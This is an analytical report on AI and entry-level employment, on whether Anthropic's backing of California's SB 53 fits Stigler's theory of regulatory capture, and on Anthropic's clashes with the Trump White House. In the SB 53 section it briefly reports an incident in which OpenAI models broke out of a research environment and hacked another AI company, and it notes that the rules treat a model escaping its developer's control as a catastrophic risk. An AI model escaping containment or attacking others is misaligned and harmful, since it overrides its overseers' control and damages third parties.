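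Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the report was very strong, since most people who want to work already have jobs. But hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and employers who are short of workers usually have to raise wages faster than that. None of these figures shows that AI caused the weakness, because retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a labor force.

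### Explanations other than AI

Companies started using ChatGPT around the time that interest rates rose sharply and the pandemic hiring boom ended. Higher rates, the end of the boom and moving office work abroad could each have led companies to employ fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. For workers aged 22–25, they measured the difference in employment growth since November 2022 between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed.

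| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accepted that rates affect overall employment but said they were not a good explanation for why entry-level hiring had fallen so much more.

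Over-hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI was already diverging during the pandemic. But if companies had simply hired too many young programmers in 2021, the correction should have stopped once employment returned to normal. By November 2022, employment in the more exposed occupations was roughly back to its pre-pandemic level relative to the less exposed ones, and it has fallen well below that level since. The gap also remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded.

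Outsourcing could explain part of the gap, because companies can often hire people in other countries for jobs that can be done from home. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only slightly, but Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Controlling for it cuts the gap by about half, and the 8 points that remain with all three controls are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. The education advocacy group All4Ed (2026) cites earlier Cleveland Fed research showing that college graduates have been finding jobs more slowly for decades, since long before the pandemic or ChatGPT.

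But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, so a comparison that removes the effect of education may also remove some of the effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which a general decline in demand for graduates would not explain. AI is probably responsible for some of the fall in hiring, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

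These objections apply more strongly to the figure of 1.5 million missing jobs. The Burning Glass researchers mention interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes, and a national trend line can't distinguish their effects from AI's.

### How Amodei changed his account

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei repeated the claim about half of entry-level jobs but attached a warning to all the essay's predictions: "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." He thought powerful AI could arrive in one or two years but allowed that it could take considerably longer. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and said it could create a class of people who were unemployed or earned very little.

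In May 2026 he sounded more like his critics. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. He mentioned the Jevons paradox, which Torsten Slok had used to argue that cheaper professional services would create more work.

Amodei had already described this process in January as the usual effect of automation, and had given four reasons to think AI would be different. He later changed how much weight he put on the process.

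In June he returned to the idea of significant, lasting job losses, which he said might be "an intrinsic property of the technology." He called for government responses such as wage insurance and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The following month McCrory published evidence that no such losses were visible yet.

The statements are compatible if Amodei thinks people will work alongside AI for a while and lose out once it can do the remaining 10%. That would be a reasonable position, and McCrory leaves some room for it, conceding that standard economic models allow for much more extreme outcomes if AI begins to automate innovation. But without a date for the change between stages, either a strong or a terrible job market in 2027 would fit Amodei's account. The original forecast was more useful to students and governments because it had numbers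 and a deadline.

### What other forecasters expect

"I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," McCrory wrote, "at least not because of AI." His forecast runs to July 2027, almost three years before Amodei's deadline, so both men could turn out to be right.

Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion* from the consulting firm McKinsey, think the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to move to new ones. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending mainly on how fast companies automate.

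McKinsey's figure of 11 million is close to the 10 million additional unemployed people at the bottom of Amodei's range. But McKinsey expects the change to take about twice as long as Amodei's five years, and expects growing occupations to need workers. Still, only about one in seven of the people who have to change occupations could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of the job market, mostly in office support, sales and transportation, whereas Amodei's examples include junior lawyers and consultants.

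The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects gradual change. According to Lichtenberg, it projects slower growth through 2034 for occupations such as technical writing, data entry and customer support. Official projections rely heavily on past patterns, so they would probably miss a sudden change like the one Amodei predicts.

### Where this leaves Amodei and Huang

The fast version of Amodei's forecast was wrong. One year after the interview, unemployment was between 4.1% and 4.3%, and employers had eliminated far fewer than half of entry-level office jobs. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, thought a drop in white-collar employment was very likely within two years. His forecast has been more accurate so far, since the Burning Glass figures show a decline, though it began before he made the forecast.

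Amodei was right about who would be affected first and how it would start. Young workers in exposed occupations have lost ground, mainly because companies are hiring fewer of them, and the gap has grown since he spoke. He deserves only partial credit, because the gap had already opened by May 2025. Half of these jobs would disappear by 2030, or unemployment would reach 10%, only if the trend accelerated, which the data do not yet show.

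Huang has been right about the overall job market. Total employment has grown since ChatGPT appeared, and building AI is creating some work. Rainey attributes part of November's gain of 13,000 manufacturing jobs to investment in AI. But Huang also argued that more productive companies always hire more people, which is hard to reconcile with the decline in employment among beginners in jobs where AI automates tasks.

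A direct test of Huang's claim would compare companies that adopt AI with companies that do not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the reasons a company adopted it in such studies. A growing company that buys AI tools and then hires more people might have hired them anyway.

The next age group may provide better evidence. Young people who could not get a first office job in 2024 or 2025 are now reaching their late twenties without the experience employers expect at that age. In the Stanford data, employment of 26–30-year-olds has also grown more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, but the difference, about 5 points, is too small to distinguish from zero. If Huang is right, demand for cheaper services should start to bring these people into office work. If Amodei is right, the employment gap should spread to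 their age group and then to people in their thirties.

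## Who gains from the rules Anthropic supported

The best evidence on Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is the text of the rules. It shows which companies have to do what, regardless of why Amodei supported the rules or Sacks opposed them.

### Stigler's theory

The charge rests on a theory that the Chicago economist George Stigler published in 1971. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

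Stigler thought an industry could want four things from the government: money, control over the entry of new rivals, limits on substitutes for its product, and help in fixing prices. Money is often the least attractive because new firms enter the industry to share it, which control over entry prevents. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

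Stigler's main example was trucking, a substitute for rail that was taking short-distance freight from the railroads by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler then compared weight limits across the states and found them stricter where railroads carried freight over short distances and were most exposed to competition from trucks. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good, so the railroads were not the only influence.

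A ProMarket essay marking the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article said that he overclaimed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's argument. In his view, even rules that improve health or safety can hurt competition. Large drug companies can afford the trials that regulators require more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to close.

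The theory raises four questions about each rule Anthropic supported: does it cost rivals more than it costs Anthropic, did Anthropic shape the text, does it keep new companies out, and which other large firms wanted it?

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies only to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual computer calculations). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company that meets this test and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

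The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might escape its developer's control.

| Duty of a company that trains a frontier model | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
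|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Basic facts and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a review every year |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Normally every three months |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
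| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum civil penalty under the transparency rules | None | $1 million per violation |

Amodei's claim that the law exempts any company with revenue below $500 million is therefore slightly overstated. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic facts, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general cannot seek these penalties from it, but an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Most startups have none of these duties, because they build on other companies' models or train much smaller ones.

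Few startups could reach SB 53's training threshold, and the price of computing keeps out far more new competitors than the law does. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. A company that can pay that can also afford to publish a list of the languages its model supports, as the law requires.

The revenue threshold also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, and the law firm Steptoe warned in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that these could include major investors. But the statute defines an affiliate by control, so a small developer would normally lose its lighter treatment only if a large company controlled it.

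Companies just above SB 53's revenue threshold have the strongest case for complaint. If the full set of duties cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its October 2026 rate of $80 billion a year. A $1 million fine would likewise equal about 18 hours of revenue for the smaller company and less than seven minutes for Anthropic. SB 53 could therefore give Anthropic a small advantage over a mid-sized rival, but not over the new startups that Sacks said he was defending.

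The exemption alone does not disprove capture. Stigler found that small firms often get better terms from government than their size would suggest, because they have political influence too. In 1959, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. The exemption still counts in Anthropic's favor because it covers a potential competitor during the years when it is most vulnerable.

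### Who shaped the law and who wanted it

Anthropic had some influence on the bill's text, since Amodei says it proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. But opponents also won many changes. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The higher threshold helped smaller developers, and the other two changes helped all the large ones, including Anthropic.

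The committee listed more than 50 supporters, including labor unions, children's advocates, AI safety groups and the University of California. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. Most technology trade groups opposed the bill or wanted it amended, which is some evidence against the theory that established companies obtain regulation to protect themselves as a group.

Some of the trade groups wanted smaller companies to face more regulation. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the law should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build powerful models. Their point about safety was reasonable, but Anthropic's position on this issue was better for startups.

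Anthropic had a different reason to want the law. In its letter of support, it wrote that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A developer can satisfy the reporting rule with the model documentation it already publishes. Without the law, Anthropic wrote, companies "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A company that already spends money on safety gains when its rivals can't save money by doing less. Anthropic openly described this commercial advantage as "a level playing field". The rivals it had in mind were other large developers, and the provision that gives Anthropic this advantage also benefits the public.

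Anthropic has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar will join the company as chief global affairs officer, an appointment that deserves some suspicion. He was earlier one of three leaders of a working group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing a previous bill, and SB 53 drew on the group's June 2025 report. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He also co-wrote, with 12 others, a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

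The working group's advice did not match what Anthropic wanted, although the movement of people between policy work and a regulated company is a familiar route to regulatory capture. The group cautioned against thresholds based on company size, while Anthropic supported one. The group also emphasized independent evaluation, which the final law does not require.

### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

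In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This changes how SB 53 applies to the company. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

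"Most" implies that some Claude models exceeded the threshold, and one is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer. But many of the duties under SB 53 apply only to frontier models. For a Claude model below the threshold, Anthropic doesn't have to publish a report, and the law only encourages it to report a critical safety incident. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of the company's foundation models.

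A reporting threshold based on computing power helps Anthropic more than its rivals if, as Anthropic believes, it trains models more efficiently than they do. A competitor that needed twice as much computing to build an equally capable model could have to report to the state when Anthropic did not. Legislators chose the threshold to identify the most powerful models, but it also penalizes companies that train less efficiently.

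Anthropic has not tried to keep this advantage. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53. He said it had proposed since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported his view that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. McCandlish also said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Kahn described that incident, in which OpenAI models broke out of a research environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company.

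Anthropic asked for a rule likely to cover more of its own products, which is not what Sacks's theory predicts. Still, it did not publish the training figures that best supported its proposal until six months later. Developers usually keep such figures secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell which models SB 53 covers. Brookings estimated in *What is California's AI safety law* that the law applied to five to eight companies, but also wrote that no existing model met the threshold, which is hard to believe given Kaplan's account.

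### The moratorium

Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium gives weaker support to the charge of regulatory capture. In a New York Times op-ed in June 2025, Amodei argued against the ten-year moratorium and called for a federal transparency standard. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company had already been lobbying members of Congress to oppose the moratorium. Albergotti expected the lobbying to make little difference.

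The Senate's 99–1 vote suggests he was right. Anthropic could have decided the outcome only by changing the votes of nearly half the Senate. States wanted to keep their own powers, and senators from both parties had reasons unrelated to Claude to agree with them.

The moratorium on all state AI laws, a priority for Microsoft and Meta, would also have helped established companies. It would have spared startups the cost of following different rules on subjects such as discrimination. But startups gain almost nothing from blocking a law like SB 53, which barely affects them, and the savings go to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic itself. If capture means using government power to suit the industry, companies can do it by preventing rules as well as by writing them.

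The timing also weakens Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the states' enthusiasm. Albergotti counted about 600 state AI bills in 2024, of which 100 became law. That was before Amodei made his job forecast or Anthropic campaigned against the moratorium. New York's legislature had also passed the RAISE Act by the time of the Senate vote, two months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The RAISE Act had higher penalties than SB 53, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

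Anthropic was not the main force behind SB 53 either. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and an earlier version had passed the state senate 37–0. Anthropic's endorsement probably helped by showing that a large developer could accept the law, but it came only three weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

### The money on each side

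Anthropic's opponents spent more on lobbying. In 2024, the year before the dispute, Anthropic reported $720,000 in federal lobbying expenses, while Meta reported about $24 million. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so these totals show each company's overall lobbying capacity rather than its spending on this dispute.

Election spending is more directly connected to AI regulation. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The group supports a single national policy on AI and opposes candidates who favor stricter state rules. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

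By these figures, the side against state rules started with at least five times as much money as Anthropic gave. This shows that other large AI investors expected to lose from the kind of rules Anthropic wanted. If those rules had mainly protected established companies from startups, OpenAI's president would have had less reason to fund a campaign against them. The gap does not show that Anthropic's motives were better, since a company seeking regulatory capture can also be outspent.

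### The draft bill of October 2026

The strongest evidence that Anthropic shapes rules to suit itself came in October 2026, a year after Sacks's post, when Politico obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the models, and developers could pay those evaluators.

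Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, identified several provisions that would favor developers:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no standards or licenses. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm of an order to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

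- The bill would preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, and would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

- The Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Anthropic had opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state laws without a federal alternative. This draft included one, so the company had not strictly reversed its position. But the federal rules were weak enough that large developers might well have preferred them to what the states would do next. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, originally preempted state frontier laws too, though Hashim judged it much stronger overall. The newsletter Transformer reported in December that Trahan's revised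 version would leave stronger state laws in place.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quoted this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but was not satisfied, and thought that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough", and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Nine days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* that the company wanted California to be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk.

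The draft fits Stigler's theory better than it fits Sacks's accusation, because it looks more like an industry seeking lenient regulation than one company seeking harsh regulation to keep others out. Sacks predicted that Anthropic would use state laws as a step toward federal approval of every new model. Its draft would have removed those state laws and made it hard for the government to stop any model. All frontier developers would have benefited, including Anthropic's largest competitors, and the public would have been harmed if the evaluators missed something.

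### What could still be true

Anthropic may also gain from regulation in ways that do not appear in SB 53's text, most simply through its reputation. Albergotti thought that opposing the White House might make Anthropic look more principled to AI researchers and help it recruit them. Businesses may also trust a supplier that asks for oversight. Any competitor can earn these gains by behaving the same way, so they are a poor example of regulatory capture.

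Limits on open models would be a better parallel to the Texas truck limits, because open models are a substitute for Claude, much as trucks were for railroads. SB 53 does not restrict the release of weights. It requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights, but they can still publish others. The trade groups did find the law unclear on whether a developer remains responsible after someone else substantially modifies its model. That uncertainty matters more to a company that publishes weights than to Anthropic. A future law that required every developer to be able to recall a model would be much closer to the Texas limits.

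Stigler treated tariffs as a form of control over entry, and export controls that deny foreign rivals the best chips can have a similar effect. But Anthropic's American competitors benefit from these controls just as much as Anthropic does.

Licensing would be the most serious case because it would let a regulator directly control who enters the market. Clark's reported "stepping stone" remark is the main evidence that Anthropic wants this, and the October draft is evidence against it. Anthropic's letter to Newsom moved slightly back toward government control, but asking a court to stop a particular model is very different from making every developer wait for permission.

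Several kinds of evidence would make the charge convincing. Internal documents might show that Anthropic chose a rule because it would hurt smaller or open developers. The company might lobby to remove the exemptions it now defends, or support a safety test that only its own methods could pass. Developers might start keeping their revenue below $500 million or stop training frontier models because of compliance costs, as small banks closed after Dodd-Frank.

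California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. Lowering the training threshold while keeping the revenue threshold would bring more Claude models, but few startups, under the rules. Sacks would have a much better case if Anthropic argued for lowering the revenue threshold too.

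## Why the White House turned against Anthropic in 2025

White House staff had been criticizing Anthropic since at least May 2025, before Sacks complained about the company. Its public warnings were only one of their reasons.

### What White House staff objected to in May

The most direct evidence is a Semafor report of 30 May 2025, two days after Axios published Amodei's job forecast. Albergotti wrote that the forecast had annoyed the Trump administration's AI policy staff.

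The forecast took up one sentence of an article mostly about lobbying. Anthropic's campaign against the moratorium had angered the same staff, who had come to see the company as an obstacle. According to one person familiar with a White House meeting, officials there complained about Anthropic's efforts and its hiring of former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra.

Another grievance was that Ben Buchanan, a former Biden official who advised Anthropic, opposed the administration's decision to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips. The deal would also bring Gulf investment to the United States, and officials hoped it would draw the two countries closer to the United States and crowd out China. Buchanan had helped design the diffusion rule, which had restricted such sales.

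Clark was more measured in public. At a Semafor event the week before, he said the United States would want data centers in many countries to run on American chips. But he said that if AI became as powerful as Amodei expected, those data centers would be like factories that can make "both cars and tanks", and their security would need close attention.

The forecast probably annoyed White House staff who already disliked Anthropic, since they are unlikely to have formed their view of the company in the two days after the Axios interview. Albergotti's sources were anonymous, and he did not report that Trump or Sacks shared the annoyance or that anyone acted on it.

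Clark's comparison also shows why Anthropic's warnings are hard to separate from its policies. Executives who expect AI to be as useful for war as for business will want tight control over where the chips go, whether or not they say so publicly. If Amodei had kept his beliefs to himself, Anthropic would probably still have fought the moratorium, supported export controls, and angered the White House almost as much.

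### Which grievances came first

In *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, Kahn (2026) described several other causes of the bad relationship. The table lists them along with Anthropic's support for SB 53 and the complaints that officials made to Semafor.

| Grievance | Date | Before the job forecast of 28 May 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's Facebook post calling Trump a "feudal warlord" | Before the November 2024 election | Yes |
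| No donations to Trump and no public flattery | From the start of Trump's second term | Yes |
| Break with two law firms that settled with Trump | March 2025 | Yes |
| Support for tighter chip export controls | March 2025 onward | Yes |
| Hiring of Biden officials | By May 2025 | Yes |
| An adviser's opposition to the Gulf chip deal | May 2025 | Almost certainly |
| Lobbying against the moratorium | By May 2025 | Almost certainly |
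| Limits on law-enforcement uses of Claude | Old policy, dispute reported in September 2025 | The policy did, but the known complaints came later |
| Endorsement of SB 53 | 8 September 2025 | No |

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) summarizes a Wall Street Journal profile in which sources said Sacks saw three Biden-era hires as a sign that Anthropic would not support his agenda. Anthropic also employed Republicans, including the lobbyist Mary Croghan, who had worked in Trump's first administration. But Kelly had run Biden's AI Safety Institute and Buchanan had helped write a rule that Trump scrapped, so officials who were dismantling Biden's AI policy could easily conclude that Anthropic had hired the people behind it.

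The break with the law firms was more openly political and had nothing to do with AI. Skadden and Latham & Watkins had reached settlements with Trump, and Amodei reportedly told his staff that he would not work with firms that gave in to what he saw as an attack on the rule of law.

The role of the Facebook post, in which Amodei urged friends to vote for Kamala Harris, is less clear. He wrote it before the election and later deleted it, but the Journal profile did not come out until September 2025. Officials may not have known about the post in May, so it could have confirmed an opinion of him they already held.

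Some of Trump's advisers had objected to AI warnings before they joined the government. In July 2024, JD Vance, then a senator, told a congressional hearing he worried about "preemptive overregulation attempts" that would entrench the largest technology companies. Musk, an important adviser early in Trump's second term, had long called Claude "woke AI". Sacks and Krishnan had both worked for him at Twitter.

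This history is some evidence that the warnings mattered, because these men distrusted companies that talked about existential risk and asked for rules. But they initially criticized OpenAI as much as Anthropic, so their distrust cannot explain why the administration was attacking only Anthropic by the end of 2025.

### Limits on police and surveillance work

In September 2025, Anthropic's terms of service caused a new dispute. Two senior officials told Semafor that hostility to the company had deepened because it would not let law-enforcement agencies use Claude for some purposes. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, reported that Anthropic had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. The company's usage policy prohibited domestic surveillance, which restricted how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration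 and Customs Enforcement could use the model.

Anthropic's policy had long been in effect, so the company had not written it to defy Trump. But it did not define domestic surveillance in a law-enforcement setting, and the officials worried that Anthropic was enforcing it selectively for political reasons. One of them said the policy amounted to a moral judgment about how these agencies do their jobs. OpenAI's policy prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that legal monitoring by the police was acceptable.

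According to the officials, Claude models were in some cases the only top-tier models cleared for top-secret work, so a contractor who needed one could not simply switch to a competitor to avoid the limits. Albergotti contrasted Claude with Microsoft Office, which a government agency can use to count weapons or pencils without asking Microsoft.

This dispute was about how Anthropic behaved as a supplier. A company that had never warned about AI could have had the same argument with the FBI. But officials might have been slower to suspect political motives if they had not already considered Anthropic an opponent.

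### How Sacks explained his criticism

Sacks gave more than one reason for criticizing Anthropic. In a post on 14 October, he accused the company of "fear-mongering", which makes its warnings central to his complaint. A couple of days later, as Axios reported, he objected instead that the company presented itself as an enemy of the administration.

Sacks then made his priorities clearer in a quarrel with Reid Hoffman, writing that "the real issue is not research" but Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* connected this remark to the company's opposition to the moratorium and its support for SB 53. On this account, Sacks objected to the warnings mainly because he thought they helped Anthropic get state laws passed.

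The timing can support either view, since Sacks was answering Clark's essay but posted soon after SB 53 became law. Sacks might have ignored or merely mocked the same essay in a year when California was not regulating AI.

Sacks later endorsed a simpler explanation. In early March 2026, a social media commentator called Anthropic's troubles with the government a "Hype Tax", and Sacks reposted the comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The phrase suggests that Anthropic had caused these troubles by making exaggerated claims about its own technology. A repost is weak evidence of what Sacks thought in 2025, but it shows he was happy for people to see the warnings as a cause.

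### Amodei's leaked memo

Amodei gave his own explanation in a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, which leaked in early March 2026 during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes his list of the "real reasons" the Pentagon and the administration did not like the company:

1. Anthropic had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, had "donated a lot".

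2. It had not given Trump "dictator-style praise", while Altman had.

3. It had supported AI regulation, which was against the administration's agenda.

4. It had "told the truth about a number of AI policy issues (like job displacement)".

5. It had kept to its "red lines", the uses of Claude it would not allow, "with integrity".

The warnings are only one of these five reasons, and job displacement appears in parentheses as an example. The last reason mostly concerns the Pentagon dispute of 2026, so it explains less about 2025.

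Amodei had an incentive to describe the conflict this way. The five reasons he gave all make Anthropic look principled, and the first two make OpenAI look corrupt. He also wrote that he mainly wanted to stop OpenAI's employees from believing Altman's version of events, and called them "sort of a gullible bunch". He left out causes less flattering to him, such as the "feudal warlord" post and the hiring of several of Biden's AI officials.

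He was not neutral about OpenAI's donations either. According to The Currency's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, in conversations with colleagues he had called Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump super PAC "evil" and compared rival AI companies to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product.

On 5 March, Amodei apologized for the memo's tone. "It was a difficult day for the company," he wrote in a post (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He explained that he had written the memo within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). He did not say which of the five reasons, if any, he would take back.

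Others have supported parts of the list. Kahn thought Amodei's diagnosis was probably correct. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a right-leaning group that lobbies for AI regulation, told Kahn that Anthropic had probably underestimated the importance of relationships and money in Washington. He thought the main problem was that other technology companies did whatever the administration wanted and Anthropic did not. His support for regulation may incline him to sympathize with the company.

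The Semafor report supports the fourth reason better than the memo does, because it came out nine months earlier and relied on people familiar with the White House's complaints. It confirms that the job forecast annoyed officials, but neither the report nor the memo shows that the forecast did much more.

### What the hostility cost in 2025

For all the angry posts, the federal government kept buying from Anthropic throughout 2025.

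| Date | Event | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July | The Pentagon awards a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million | Gain |
| Summer | Amodei talks with Trump at an energy and AI summit in Pennsylvania | Gain |
| 12 August | The government accepts an offer of Claude for $1 per agency | Gain in access, almost no revenue |
| 4 September | Amodei is absent from a White House dinner for technology leaders | Cost |
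| September | Trump takes other technology executives on his UK state visit | Cost |
| October | Sacks attacks the company repeatedly | Cost |
| By 21 October | The White House approves the Claude app for government use | Gain |
| Late October | Amodei meets Trump again at a dinner in Japan | Gain |
| December | The health department makes Claude available to all its staff | Gain |

The Pentagon agreement is the clearest sign that the hostility had not yet affected government purchasing. It came about six weeks after the Semafor report, and Anthropic got the same terms as its competitors. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon had split $600 million evenly among Anthropic, Google and xAI, after awarding $200 million to OpenAI the month before. The Pentagon would pay the full amounts only if it used all its contract options, which it did not promise to do.

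The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year over two years. That is about 1% of the nearly $10 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic was on track to reach by the end of 2025, an estimate from Kahn (2025), *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. Losing the agreement would have hurt the company's standing with defense customers more than its finances.

The offer brought in almost no money, since each agency paid $1 for up to a year of use, but it was valuable because it got federal employees used to Claude before the price went up. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, opened the offer to all three branches. GSA (2025) quoted its acting head, Michael Rigas, praising the deal as proof that the United States was "setting the standard for how governments adopt AI". The announcement came ten weeks after White House staff had complained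 about Anthropic, so the hostility was not shared across the government.

It did not stop agencies from using Claude after Sacks's attack, either. FedScoop reported that the Department of Health and Human Services made Claude available to all its staff in December under the $1 deal.

Amodei's absence from the September dinner is weak evidence by itself of a rift with the White House, since Huang, who was on much better terms with the administration, did not attend either, and Musk said he was invited but could not go. But according to Kahn, the White House did not invite Amodei. Trump also did not include him among the technology executives on his state visit to the UK later that month.

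The dinner gave executives a chance to please the president in person. *Trump hosts top tech CEOs, not including Elon Musk* (Price and Megerian, 2025) describes how Trump went around the table asking how much each company was investing in the country. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Tim Cook of Apple each answered $600 billion. Anthropic still had some access to White House events, since one of its executives attended an event of the administration's AI education task force.

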